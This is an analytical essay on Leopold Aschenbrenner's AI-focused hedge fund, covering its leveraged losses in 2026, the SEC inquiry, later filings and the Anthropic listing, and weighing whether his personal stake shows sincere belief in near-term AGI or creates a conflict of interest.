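In the first sense, a fund with $100 of capital borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares. If the shares fall 22%, the fund loses $66. It still owes $200, so the whole loss comes out of the $100, and investors lose 66% of their money. That is almost exactly what happened to the fund in July. The Journal, however, described heavier borrowing, about three to four dollars for each dollar of capital.

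| Borrowed per $1 of capital | Holdings per $1 of capital | Capital lost after a 22% fall | Fall that costs 67% of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | $3 | 66% | 22% |
| $3 | $4 | 88% | 17% |
| $4 | $5 | All of it, with debts unpaid | 13% |

These calculations assume that the fund held one basket of shares, bought with a fixed amount of debt, and did nothing while prices fell. A 30% fall in everything it owned would have wiped out 90% of its capital in the first row and all of it in the other two, yet the fund survived. Part of the difference is that about a third of its assets were private holdings, whose stated values didn't drop with the market. Some of its public shares may also have fallen less than SanDisk did, and it was selling as prices fell.

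Other omissions make the calculations too optimistic. They leave out losses on software shorts, interest on the loans, any options or swaps, and the way leverage grows as prices fall. After the 22% drop in the example, the fund has $234 of shares and $34 of capital, so its holdings are almost seven times its capital. To get back to three times, it must sell $132 of shares, more than half of what it has left, while others are selling too.

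A forced sale at a discount adds to the loss. If the shares in the example fell only 14%, to $258, and the fund then sold them all for 10% less than that, it would receive about $232 and repay $200. Investors would be left with about $32, slightly less than after the 22% fall.

The Free Press likened Aschenbrenner's approach to "going full Kelly", which it explains as Wall Street slang for seeking the highest possible return without regard to risk. The actual Kelly criterion is a formula for how much to bet to make money grow as fast as possible over the long run. For shares, the best ratio of holdings to capital is roughly the expected yearly return above the cost of borrowing, divided by the square of the shares' volatility (how widely their returns swing in a typical year). With volatility of 40%, a ratio of four makes sense only for someone who expects the shares to return 64% a year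 above borrowing costs, because 0.64 ÷ 0.4² = 4. Aschenbrenner may well have expected that much. But if the true figure were 32%, still a very high return, the formula would allow a ratio of only two, and an investor who kept to four would in the long run earn no more than the interest on cash.

### What investors lost

The reported dollar figures for the loss are inconsistent. Lutz (2026), in *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI*, reports that the fund told investors it had lost an estimated $30 billion in July, which The New Yorker called the largest drawdown in hedge-fund history. If that was 67% of its capital, the fund started the month with about $45 billion, the peak figure that CNBC and the Journal gave. It should then have had about $15 billion left, but most reports put the remainder at around $10 billion.

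The New York Times reported a lower peak of more than $30 billion, plus tens of billions in borrowed money, according to Dina (2026), *The SEC wants to know who lent Aschenbrenner the money*. A 67% loss on $30 billion would be $20 billion, leaving $10 billion. The Times's figure is also close to the $29 billion that the fund's published returns imply for the end of June. It is consistent with all the other reported figures except the $30 billion loss, which would have left investors with almost nothing. Until the fund publishes accounts, the evidence only narrows the loss to between $20 billion and $30 billion.

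The percentages are more reliable because they agree with one another. The fund had gained 439% by the end of June, so $100 invested on 1 January had become $539. The fund then lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, which left $189, according to 每日经济新闻's *三季度巨亏65%后，“AI股神”仍极度看多* (2026). This matches, after rounding, the 88.5% gain the fund reported for the year to the end of September. Since the fund lost 67% in July alone, it must have gained about 6% over August and September.

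This also shows that the 439% return was after fees, which was unclear from the earlier reports. If it had been before a 20% performance fee, investors would have been up only about 351% at the end of June. They would then have finished September up 88.5% if they had lost 58% in the quarter, but the fund reported a 65% loss.

An investor's result depended almost entirely on when they invested. The table uses the fund's reported returns and assumes the investor made no later deposits or withdrawals.

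| $1 million invested on | Value on 30 June 2026 | Value on 30 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2025 | $16.2 million | $5.7 million |
| 1 January 2026 | $5.4 million | $1.9 million |
| 1 June 2026 | $1.5 million | $510,000 |
| 1 July 2026 | $1 million | $350,000 |

The fund is up 88.5% for the year, but an investor who joined on 1 July lost 65% and needs a gain of 186% to break even.

As a group, the investors were probably still ahead, unless large sums had come in through other vehicles whose recent totals are not public. The main partnership had raised $4.35 billion by September 2026, and the fund, by then without debt, still managed more than $10 billion.

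### The SEC's inquiry

In August the SEC sent subpoenas to Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup and Bank of America, all of which had done substantial business with the fund. The New York Times first reported the subpoenas on August 24. Dina reports that the SEC asked when the fund had made its trades, requested its correspondence with lenders about its borrowing, and told the banks to preserve any information they had about the fund.

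A subpoena demands evidence and does not imply a finding of wrongdoing. Parmar, Doherty and White (2026), in *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness*, note that such an inquiry doesn't make a firm the focus of an investigation and can end without enforcement action. The fund said that regulators could be expected to examine a high-profile fund after a dramatic loss, and that it would cooperate. Coverage up to the end of November mentions no charges against the fund or the banks.

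### The September filing

By 6 August the fund was back with a $400 million bet, according to *Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI fund lost most of its value* (Stanciuc, 2026). CNBC reported that it returned to public markets in September. Its Form 13F total was $1.58 billion at the end of that month, down from $20.24 billion three months earlier, according to *季虧65%仍喊多 AI股神信件點名輸家* (黃, 2026).

That is a drop of 92%, mainly because the fund had sold most of its US-listed shares to Citadel and used the proceeds to pay its debts. Most of what it still owned was in private companies, which don't appear on the form. Klotter (2026), in *Nicht schon wieder*, took the drop to mean that the fund had lost 92% of its value in 2026, but the fund was up for the year.

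Nine positions remained. The largest was a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian cloud company that rents out computing for AI, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The fund also held shares in CleanSpark ($39 million), IREN ($21 million), Bitdeer ($20 million) and Fermi ($11 million), and call options on Nebius, SanDisk, Bloom Energy and an exchange-traded fund of memory companies. The shares add up to about $530 million, so the other $1.05 billion or so is the notional value of the calls.

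AI shares fell sharply again in October, with SharonAI dropping 58% and IREN 41%. The filing shows only what the fund held on 30 September, so the fund may have sold before the fall. If it kept all of its SharonAI shares, it lost about $255 million on them in October, or roughly 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. It had no loans outstanding, so no lender could force it to sell. The 88.5% gain runs only to the end of September and excludes any losses in October.

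### Anthropic's listing and the November letter

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 18 November at $83 each and raised about $81.3 billion, the largest share listing in history, 黃 reports. The shares closed at $97.17 on their first day of trading, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. Lutz confirms that Aschenbrenner had kept his early stake. If the stake was worth $5 billion when Anthropic was valued at $965 billion, it would now be worth between $7 billion and $8 billion, allowing for the new shares the company issued.

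The listing turned the fund's biggest private holding into a public one. In a letter that the Journal reviewed and Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* summarises, Aschenbrenner told investors that the portfolio is now about 70% public shares and 30% private stakes. But if the fund's Anthropic shares are worth $7 billion or more and it manages somewhat over $10 billion, Anthropic probably accounts for more than half of its money, so the fund has not gone back to owning a broad set of listed companies. Aschenbrenner wrote that he might reduce the holding, but that Anthropic would be his largest position even if he were building the portfolio from scratch.

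The letter, dated 24 November, is more than 160 pages long, and much of it consists of forecasts. On 29 November, 黃 described a version circulating online as unverified, but the Journal had reported the main facts about losses and risk after reading the letter itself. Aschenbrenner blamed leverage for the summer's losses. His new rule is "Volatility, yes; existential risk, even if we are totally wrong, never," according to Dina (2026) in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*.

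For now the fund neither borrows nor sells short. That removes the danger that nearly ended it in July, but the fund can still lose a great deal. If its Anthropic stake makes up 60% of the portfolio and halves in value, the fund loses 30% even if everything else holds its value.

The fund also grew from the eight employees it reported in June to about 30 by November. The Verge counted only four investment professionals among the eight, for a portfolio of tens of billions of dollars. The letter lists 20 people who joined during the year, including a new chief compliance officer, Kimberly Summe. The fund is still looking for a chief risk officer, the most important of the new posts. The value of that post will depend on whether the officer can overrule the founder, which none of the reports addresses.

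Five days before the date on the letter, the Financial Times had described bolder plans. According to Hedgeweek's account of the report, Aschenbrenner had talked to prime brokers and investors about a relaunch, informally called "Situational Awareness 2.0", with borrowed money and possibly a new round of fundraising in 2027. JPMorgan had withdrawn its lending after the crisis. He had discussed borrowing with Jefferies, which had earlier refused to act as his prime broker because it worried about how the fund hedged its positions, and he was working with Clear Street, a specialist broker.

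Aschenbrenner told investors in the letter that the fund is not taking new money for now. He expects to sell short again one day, and possibly to borrow again at lower levels than before. This is compatible with the Financial Times report, since the newspaper also reported that nothing was final and the letter rules out borrowing and fundraising only for the present. But an investor who read only the 30 July letter, in which he said all leverage was gone, might not have expected him to be discussing new loans less than four months later. He has set no public limit on how much the fund may borrow if it starts again.

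No report through early December mentions the fund borrowing or raising money again. Its next Form 13F, covering its holdings at the end of 2026, is due in mid-February. Anthropic's shares now trade in the United States, so that filing should show outsiders for the first time exactly how many the fund owns.

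## The case that his stake shows sincere belief

Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher and former roommate of Aschenbrenner, describes the fund as a "theory of change". He told Goldman that it gives Aschenbrenner a credible voice in finance because he is in effect telling people, "I am literally putting my money where my mouth is." A writer risks little by publishing a forecast that AGI could exist by 2027. If he also invests his own money in that forecast, he loses money if it fails, so readers have some reason to think he means it. Fortune's *As AI bubble warnings mount* (2025) called the fund "essentially the financial-market expression of that faith".

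Graham Duncan, a co-founder of the investment firm East Rock Capital who invests in the fund and advises it, told Goldman that Aschenbrenner and Shulman were insiders who had built an investment vehicle around their own view. They reminded him of Michael Burry and the few other investors who foresaw the collapse of subprime mortgages. He also said that Aschenbrenner "could yet be proven wrong". The argument for Aschenbrenner's sincerity rests mostly on a statement by the fund's spokesperson that he "has almost all of his net worth invested in the fund."

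All of these people have ties to Aschenbrenner or the fund. Douglas is a friend, and the fund owns billions of dollars of shares in his employer. Duncan attended Aschenbrenner's wedding, according to Bao. The spokesperson's statement dates from October 2025, before the fund's largest gains and losses, and no filing confirms it. But the argument predates the fund, and several economists with no stake in Aschenbrenner's success have made it.

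### Why some economists trust people who bet

Shortly before the 2012 US presidential election, the forecaster Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 75–80% chance of winning and offered a critic a bet on it. The public editor of the New York Times, which published Silver's blog, thought the offer improper. The economist Alex Tabarrok defended him in Marginal Revolution's *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), arguing that a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs an honest person and that "the willingness to bet signals honest belief."

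Suppose a contract costs $75 and pays $100 if Obama wins. Someone who believes Obama has an 80% chance of winning expects to gain $5 on average. Someone who says 80% in public but privately believes 50% expects to lose $25. The bluffer can still buy the contract, but the more he exaggerates, the more he should expect to lose.

Tabarrok's colleague Robin Hanson proposed in the 1990s that scientists bet on disputed questions, so that the odds would show what they really believed. Another colleague, Bryan Caplan, credits Hanson with changing his mind about betting, and concludes in Econlib's *The most profound way I changed my mind* (2016) that "people who don't bet are knaves." One reader replied that this was harsh, since a person can be very confident and still dislike risk. Refusing a bet is therefore weak evidence of dishonesty, but this doesn't weaken the case for Aschenbrenner's sincerity,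 because he did bet.

A bet can be sincere even if it loses. In Bet On It's *The Silence of the Bets*, Caplan promises never to shame an opponent who loses to him, because the loser has more honor than people who live by "loose and idle talk". The July losses are also some evidence that Aschenbrenner's bet was sincere. In Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs*, Tabarrok describes how the economist Noah Smith arranged bets with two people so that he couldn't lose. Nobody could infer Smith's beliefs from those bets. A fund that holds both long and short positions could in principle hedge its bets in the same way, but a fund that loses 67% in a month has clearly not protected itself against being wrong.

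All these arguments concern bets with a fixed question and a settlement date. Tabarrok and his co-blogger Tyler Cowen disagree about whether an investment portfolio works the same way. Cowen, who gave Aschenbrenner a grant when he was 17, thinks people's portfolios are "their real bets". Caplan quotes this in Bet On It's *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* and replies that a portfolio covers only a narrow range of questions, bundled tightly together. Tabarrok agrees with Caplan. He argues that there are far more ways the future could go than there are assets to buy, so a portfolio can reveal at most "a few coarse beliefs".

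Caplan and Tabarrok seem right about this fund. Its shares in memory makers and power suppliers show that Aschenbrenner expected more spending on AI than the market did, but someone who expected a long building boom and no AGI could have bought the same shares. A direct bet on AGI by the end of 2027 would have required him to define AGI precisely enough for someone else to judge who had won. The fund can make or lose money without anyone deciding whether AGI has arrived.

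Cowen also suggests judging what people really think by whom they married, what they spend and how they use their time. Aschenbrenner does well on this test. He worked on controlling superhuman AI at OpenAI and has since devoted his career to the consequences of AGI. Goldman reports that his wife, Avital Balwit, wrote in June 2024 that the next five years might be her last years of work. This is arguably better evidence of sincerity than the fund, because Aschenbrenner did his OpenAI work before he had investors to persuade.

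### What a bet reveals about the bettor's probability

Suppose a contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't, and that it costs *q* dollars. A buyer who thinks the event has probability *p* expects to gain 1 − *q* with probability *p* and to lose *q* with probability 1 − *p*. The expected profit is

*p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*.

Buying is therefore profitable on average only for someone whose *p* is higher than *q*. At a price of 20 cents, the purchase shows that the buyer thinks the event is more than 20% likely, assuming he buys for profit.

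How much to stake is a separate question. The Kelly criterion, which the previous section applied to shares, also has a version for contracts like this one. A bettor who stakes a fraction *f* of his wealth multiplies that wealth by 1 − *f* + *f*/*q* if the event happens and by 1 − *f* if it doesn't. For the fastest long-run growth, he should maximise the expected logarithm of his wealth:

*p* ln(1 − *f* + *f*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *f*).

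The best fraction to bet is *f* = (*p* − *q*)/(1 − *q*). If *p* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.2, this is 0.4/0.8, or half of everything the bettor owns. Someone with $100,000 would spend $50,000 on 250,000 contracts and end with $300,000 if the event happened or $50,000 if it didn't. Staking the whole $100,000 would give a higher average result, but someone who kept doing that would eventually lose everything.

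The size of the stake therefore reveals more about the bettor's belief than the purchase alone. Someone who thinks the event 25% likely would also buy at 20 cents, but under the rule he would stake only about 6% of his wealth. An observer who knew that the bettor followed the rule could calculate his probability from his stake, using *p* = *q* + *f*(1 − *q*). Staking half his wealth would imply a probability of 60%, and staking 95% would imply 96%. On that reading, staking "almost all of his net worth" would suggest near-certainty.

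That inference is too strong for a man who was 22 when he announced the fund. Most of a young person's wealth, if it includes future earnings, is money he has yet to earn. Suppose, using invented figures, that he had $500,000 in savings and could expect to earn another $9.5 million over his career if AGI never came. His entire savings would then be 5% of his wealth. At a price of 20 cents, a 5% stake implies a probability of only 24%. Aschenbrenner made a similar point when he joked to Patel that without AGI he would still be clever and in his twenties.

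In the same joke, Aschenbrenner called the fund a hedge, because it would pay him if AI destroyed the market value of his own intelligence. People buy hedges even when they expect to lose money on them. A homeowner may pay $1,000 a year for fire insurance that returns $600 on average, because the payment comes when he needs it most. Someone who fears that AGI will take his job could sensibly pay 20 cents for a contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives, even if he thought AGI only 15% likely. The purchase would still show that he thought AGI was a real possibility.

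Silver's bet would have revealed more about his beliefs than Aschenbrenner's stake does. Tabarrok suggested that Silver toss a coin to decide which candidate to back, since he should accept either side at the odds his model implied. Someone willing to buy or sell at 78 cents must put the probability close to 78%. Aschenbrenner chose his side, so his stake gives at most a lower limit on his probability.

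None of this shows whether the bettor is right. If the real chance in the example is 10%, the contracts lose ten cents each on average, but a bettor who sincerely believes the chance is 60% will still stake half his wealth on them.

### What believers in near-term AGI should do

*AGI and the EMH*, a 2023 essay by the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish, examines how markets would look if investors expected AGI soon. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. The essay focuses on real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer in the future have less reason to save now, so borrowers must offer them higher rates. In the simplest version of the standard formula, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the expected growth rate of their consumption. If impatience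 is 1% and expected growth is 2%, the rate is 3%. If people expect AI to raise growth to 30%, the rate should be 31%.

Expecting AI to kill everyone would also raise rates, because people have less reason to save if they don't expect to live to spend the money. Long-term real rates were low when the three economists wrote, so they concluded that the market expected neither outcome within the next few decades. Anyone who disagreed could bet against long-term bonds or borrow at low rates. The economists thought shares were a less certain bet, because AGI might raise companies' profits but higher interest rates would make future profits worth less today.

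This gives the sincerity view limited support. Aschenbrenner is not predicting AGI within three years while investing as if nothing will change, which would raise the suspicion that he doesn't believe his forecast. His plan to bet against bonds eventually also follows the economists' reasoning, but Form 13F would not show whether he has made that bet.

The essay also helps show what he must believe besides an early date for AGI. An investor who expects AI to end humanity soon would do better to borrow and spend than to build a fund, since they would not live to use the returns. An investment in AGI pays off only if AGI arrives, people survive it and the law still protects their property. Aschenbrenner seems to expect all three, since he told Patel he started the fund partly because capital would matter after AGI.

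Some of his former colleagues find that hard to reconcile with his earlier work on the dangers of superhuman AI. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that Aschenbrenner either no longer worried much that AI threatened human survival or was "arguably being disingenuous". But someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 20% can be very worried and still invest for the other 80%. The fund is therefore evidence that he believes in rapid progress, but very little evidence of how seriously he takes the danger.

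### Other people's money

The main objection to the sincerity view is that a fund manager mostly bets other people's money. Kyars found that insiders held 4% of the fund in March 2026, which left about 96% to outside investors. This is compatible with the spokesperson's statement, because someone can invest nearly all their money in a fund and still own only a small share of it.

Even so, the stake was large. Four percent of the $9.28 billion in gross assets would be $371 million, though the true figure was probably lower because some of those assets were bought with borrowed money. Aschenbrenner had left OpenAI two years earlier without shares in the company, so he is very unlikely to have saved his part of that sum. It most likely came from his share of the fund's profits, which he left invested. That would still be his own money at risk, though risking recent profits may feel different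 from risking savings.

Fees make the manager's bet very different from the investors' bet. FINTRX lists a performance fee for the firm but not the rate, so the table below assumes 20% and no management fee. For a $1 billion fund, it compares the manager's gain if the fund doubles with his loss if it falls by 65%, as Aschenbrenner's did in the third quarter of 2026. The last column shows how likely doubling must be for the manager to break even on average, if those are the only two outcomes.

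| Manager's share of the fund | Gain if the fund doubles | Loss if it falls 65% | Break-even chance of doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $200 million | $0 | 0% |
| 4% | $232 million | $26 million | 10% |
| 25% | $400 million | $163 million | 29% |
| 100% | $1 billion | $650 million | 39% |

In the second row, the manager has $40 million in the fund. If it doubles, he makes $40 million on that money and collects $192 million in fees on the other investors' profit. If it falls by 65%, he loses $26 million while they lose $624 million.

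The fee has the same effect as cutting the manager's price for the earlier contract from 39 cents to 10 cents, so the bet shows only that he thinks the chance of doubling is above 10%. Suppose he privately puts it at 30%. He would expect to make about $51 million on average, while his investors should expect to lose about $206 million. He would still place the bet, and outsiders couldn't tell him from a manager who believed in it completely.

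Knab (2026) reports in *Damodaran on Situational Awareness* that Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, criticized the "2 and 20" model in August 2026. Under this model, managers charge a yearly fee of 2% of assets and 20% of profits, which Damodaran argued actively encourages them to take reckless risks. It is unknown whether Aschenbrenner's fund charged those rates. If it did, the 2% fee alone would have come to $400 million a year on $20 billion, and the manager would have earned it even in years when the fund lost money.

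The fund's terms gave Aschenbrenner unusual freedom with investors' money. Its offering documents didn't limit what securities it could buy, how concentrated its positions could be or how much it could borrow, according to the Wall Street Journal reporting that Bao relays. The investment consultancy Aksia met him in March 2025 and praised his intellect and connections, but warned its clients that hubris might lead to poor risk management, especially if the fund borrowed heavily. Most hedge funds report their results to investors monthly, but his reported quarterly, and some investors complained about the lack of information before the crisis.

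The investors accepted these terms, and many of them knew finance well. For example, Jane Street very rarely gives its money to outside managers. Their willingness to invest suggests that they found Aschenbrenner convincing in person, which is modest evidence of his sincerity, though a skilled salesman would also have convinced them.

### High-water marks

Many hedge funds limit the manager's advantage with a high-water mark. This is the highest value at which an investor has paid a performance fee, or the sum invested if no fee has been due. The manager collects a performance fee from that investor only when the holding rises above the mark. Without this rule, he could collect a fee on a gain, lose the gain, and charge again for earning it back.

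After a 65% loss, a fund would need a 186% gain to recover, which would take eleven years at 10% a year. Under a high-water mark, the manager would earn no performance fee during that time, so a large loss does hurt him financially. But the mark can also encourage him to take more risk, because a small gain below it earns him no performance fee, while a very large one would restore his fees.

The public filings don't show whether this fund has a high-water mark. If it does, the effect on Aschenbrenner depends on when the fund collects its fees, which funds commonly do once a year. BigGo Finance's *Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness Posts 65% Q3 Loss but Remains Up 88.5%* (2026) reports that the fund was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September. Someone who invested at the start of the year would therefore still be well above the mark. At a 20% rate, the manager would be due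 about $177,000 on each $1 million invested in January, even after the July losses, if the fund's value held until December.

If the fund instead collects fees every quarter, the manager had taken about $1.1 million on each of those $1 million investments by the end of June. Those investors would now not pay him again until they made the 186% gain. Under either schedule, anyone who joined on 1 July is far below the high-water mark.

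A manager can also avoid a high-water mark by raising new money, because new investors start with their own mark. In informal talks about a relaunch, which Hedgeweek reported in November, Aschenbrenner discussed possibly raising money in 2027. He would then charge fees on the new money's first profits, regardless of older investors' losses. He could offer to recover those losses before charging anyone, but no report mentions such an offer.

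### His own money and reputation

Defenders of the sincerity view can answer that the table counts only dollars. Losing $26 million is a minor setback for a billionaire but a disaster for someone with $40 million and little else. The logarithm in the Kelly formula captures this difference because it measures gains and losses in proportion to wealth.

Suppose the manager with a 4% share has all his wealth in the fund. If the fund doubles, his $40 million becomes $272 million including fees, almost seven times as much. If it falls by 65%, he is left with $14 million. By the Kelly standard, the bet improves his position only if he thinks the chance of doubling is above 35%. The threshold was 10% when counting only dollars. So the spokesperson's statement, if true, matters a great deal. The fees still have an effect, because an investor with all his wealth in the same bet and no fee income would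 need a chance of at least 60%.

Aschenbrenner's use of leverage also suggests that his belief was sincere. Damodaran argues that conviction determines how large a position an investor takes and how much he borrows to hold it. The investor must believe that the market has the price wrong and will correct it before he runs out of time. By borrowing several dollars for each dollar of capital, Aschenbrenner shortened the time he could wait. Since most of his own wealth was at stake, that choice is hard to explain unless he was very confident about timing as well as direction.

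Damodaran doesn't think this kind of confidence is a virtue. He thinks exceptional intelligence makes investors too quick to blame the market's apparent mistakes on other people's stupidity, and that early success makes this tendency worse. Someone whose fund has just gained 439% and who reads admiring profiles of himself may be sincere and still far too confident. The borrowing is therefore better evidence that Aschenbrenner believed his forecast than that he had good reason to believe it.

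Aschenbrenner also had his reputation at stake. He started without a record as an investor, and a young manager who hopes to work for another forty years has good reason to build one. However, the months after July suggest that the penalty for failure is smaller than this argument assumes. JPMorgan stopped lending to the fund, but other brokers were discussing new loans by November. Even Damodaran calls Aschenbrenner an original thinker and hopes he will return to managing money.

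His reputation as a forecaster may be harder to repair. A manager can close a fund and open another under a new name, but his essays will still be dated, and he named the fund after them. Still, in his letter of 24 November he forecast "full-on superintelligence in 2028". If he had used his forecasts only to attract money, he would have had some reason to make them vaguer after such a loss, though he also had investors to keep.

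## The case that his stake is a conflict of interest

A conflict of interest exists whenever a private interest could distort a judgement that others rely on, whether or not it does, so Aschenbrenner can have one even if he fully believes his forecasts. Investors and policymakers rely on those forecasts, and since he opened the fund he has stood to earn money when other people come to share them. If he has almost all of his net worth in the fund, as his spokesperson said, it is easier to believe that he is sincere, but the conflict is also larger because he has more to gain from persuading others.

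### What the critics object to

Most of the criticism comes from people who once worked alongside him. One former OpenAI researcher told Goldman that many colleagues agree with Aschenbrenner's arguments but disapprove of him stoking a race with China and "raising money based off AGI hype, even if the hype is justified". A former governance researcher at OpenAI said some people who worry about AI destroying humanity "basically think he sold out". They had argued for caution and regulation, and felt that he had turned their arguments into a sales pitch.

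A former strategist in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded much AI safety research, also complained that talk of a "race to AGI" can bring the race about. Effective altruists often admire people who earn money in order to give it away, but the strategist thought a fund this large was different because "you're meaningfully providing capital" to AI.

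The point about capital applies more to the fund's investment in Anthropic than to its shares in Bloom Energy. When the fund bought into Anthropic's funding round in February 2025, its money went to the company. When it buys Bloom shares on the stock exchange, the money goes to whoever sold them, and Bloom benefits only indirectly, if a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin who overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, worries instead that officials who want to speed up AI at all costs will use the essays to justify doing so, whether or not Aschenbrenner agrees with them. That would be a problem even if Aschenbrenner had never opened a fund, so it isn't really a charge of conflict of interest.

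The other critics Goldman cites spoke anonymously because they worried about the consequences of discussing powerful people. The most detailed criticism published under a name is a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by chanamessinger, written while Aschenbrenner was setting up the firm. She argued that he and his investors would gain financially from faster progress towards AGI, which gave them a reason to want it "even at the cost of safety". The backers she knew of, such as Patrick Collison, seemed to her more interested in economic and technological development than in the risks of AI, so she thought they were unlikely to push him towards safety. She also thought that anyone who stood to gain so much money and power over AGI deserved some skepticism by default.

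Her post is more tentative than the anonymous quotes. She had read only the parts of the essays relevant to the fund, and she said learning more had already made her less concerned. She also expected the essays' influence on governments to matter more than the fund.

Aschenbrenner's financial interest could lead him to exaggerate to attract investors, make statements that move the prices of shares he holds, or recommend policies that would benefit his holdings. He might also unintentionally come to believe claims that benefit him financially.

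### Attracting investors

When Aschenbrenner announced the firm in an interview with Patel, he said that "if AGI were priced in tomorrow, you could maybe make 100x." Goldman calls the essays a book-length investment thesis and thinks the essays and the fund made each other more persuasive.

The $5 million minimum meant that few readers could act on that thesis through the fund, but each one who did could generate large fees. Assuming a 20% performance fee, an investor who doubled the minimum investment would pay the manager $1 million. Aschenbrenner had no record of managing money, so investors had little besides his writing and conversation to judge him by, which gave him a reason to overstate his certainty.

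He acknowledged some of the risks when he warned Patel that the timing had to be right. The 24 July 2026 invitation to add cash is harder to defend, because the fund may have needed the money by then. The November letter is less of a problem in this respect, because the fund wasn't taking new money when he wrote it.

### Moving the prices of shares he holds

On 28 May 2026, shares in Nebius rose 6.4% after the fund disclosed that it owned 12.41 million of them. Reuters (2026) calculated that the stake had been worth $2.6 billion the day before, which made the fund the company's largest shareholder. The rise is a paper gain of about $166 million on that stake in one day, although the disclosure may not have caused all of it.

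Ten days earlier, the fund's March filing had set off a rush into much smaller companies. Moadel (2026) reports in *HIVE Digital Rockets 34%, T1 Energy Jumps 20% on Aschenbrenner Buzz* that the digital-mining company HIVE rose 34% in a morning and the energy manufacturer T1 Energy rose 20%, both on social media talk about the filing. CleanSpark, Riot and CoreWeave barely moved, even though the fund had verifiably bought more shares in some of the companies that missed the rally. Buyers seem to have followed the talk more than the filing.

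His opinions may move prices too. Goldman writes that during the DeepSeek sell-off of January 2025, a major technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine." Graham Duncan saw the episode as a sign of Aschenbrenner's credibility. But Aschenbrenner's fund was buying at the time, so it stood to gain if others stopped selling.

A manager with this much influence could buy a small company's shares, let the public find out, and sell to the people who rush to buy. The record doesn't show Aschenbrenner doing this. He had to publish the holdings that caused the excitement in May, because Form 13F is compulsory. The closest thing to a suspicious trade is the fund's sale of some Core Scientific shares the day after it disclosed its stake. But the fund soon built a much larger holding, which doesn't fit an attempt to profit from a temporary jump in the price.

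People who hear Aschenbrenner's opinions also often can't tell which outcome he would profit from. In the spring of 2026, although he was well known for his optimism about AI, his fund held puts covering billions of dollars of chip shares, and the public didn't learn of them until six weeks after the quarter ended. Even BitcoinMiningStock, a specialist tracker, got the fund's history wrong. It wrote that the fund had held no meaningful puts in its five previous filings, but two of those filings listed large ones.

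The same uncertainty surrounds his latest letter, which a stock analyst posted online in November. According to Dina, it supports Anthropic and predicts that Nvidia will lose its competitive advantage. The article's headline calls this a bet against Nvidia, but the fund had suspended short selling, so it would not necessarily profit from a fall in Nvidia's shares. The fund clearly would profit from a rise in Anthropic's shares, which were its largest position. The letter is dated six days after those shares began trading.

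### How a dishonest expert can keep an audience

Benabou and Laroque (1992), in *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets*, showed why a forecaster who misleads the market may not lose his audience when he turns out to be wrong. Their model concerns company insiders and market "gurus" who have private information, trade on it and make public announcements.

Klumpp (2006) describes a simple version in *Communication in Financial Markets with Several Informed Traders*. An asset is equally likely to turn out to be worth $1 or nothing, so its price starts at 50 cents. A speaker has private information about which it will be, and this information is usually right. He trades, makes an announcement and trades again at the new price. Then everyone learns what the asset is worth. Some speakers always report what they know, while opportunists report whatever pays best, and listeners can't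 tell the two apart.

The following numbers are invented, and they assume that the price always equals the listeners' best estimate. Suppose the speaker's information is right 80% of the time. Listeners think he is 90% likely to be honest, and they expect an opportunist to lie one time in four. An honest speaker's report is then right 80% of the time and an opportunist's 65% of the time (0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2). The chance that any given report is right is

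0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.785.

Good news therefore lifts the price to 78.5 cents, and bad news cuts it to 21.5 cents.

Suppose an opportunist receives good news, and given what he knows, the asset is worth 80 cents on average. If he buys at 50 cents and reports the truth, he expects to gain 30 cents. But he can do better by selling short at 50 cents and announcing bad news. The price falls to 21.5 cents, and he closes the short position for a gain of 28.5 cents. He then buys the asset at 21.5 cents and holds it until the truth comes out, which earns him another 58.5 cents on average. By lying, he expects to make 87 cents in total, almost three times as much as he would by telling the truth.

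Four times out of five, the asset then turns out to be worth $1 and everyone can see that his report was wrong. But honest speakers are also wrong one time in five, so listeners can't be sure that he lied. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the chance that he is honest falls from 90% to

(0.9 × 0.2) ÷ (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.35) ≈ 0.84.

Three correct reports in a row bring it back above 90%, and he can lie again. He can get away with this because his information is imperfect. An honest speaker with perfect information would never be wrong, so a single false report would expose him. Benabou and Laroque conclude that an opportunist can manipulate prices repeatedly "without ever being fully found out", and that limits on insiders' trading may be needed where honesty is hard to check.

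The scheme works only if listeners have some reason to trust the speaker. Klumpp explains that they would ignore him if they knew he was an opportunist who would speak only once. There must be either a real chance that he is honest or a reputation for him to build over many announcements.

AI forecasts are even harder for listeners to check than the announcements in the model. In the example, listeners learn the truth after every announcement, but a forecast that AGI could plausibly exist by 2027 takes three years to check, and people could still disagree then about whether it was "plausible". For most of that time, listeners couldn't tell an honest mistake from a deliberate exaggeration. This makes deception possible but isn't evidence of it, and nobody has shown that Aschenbrenner told the public one thing while trading on the opposite belief.

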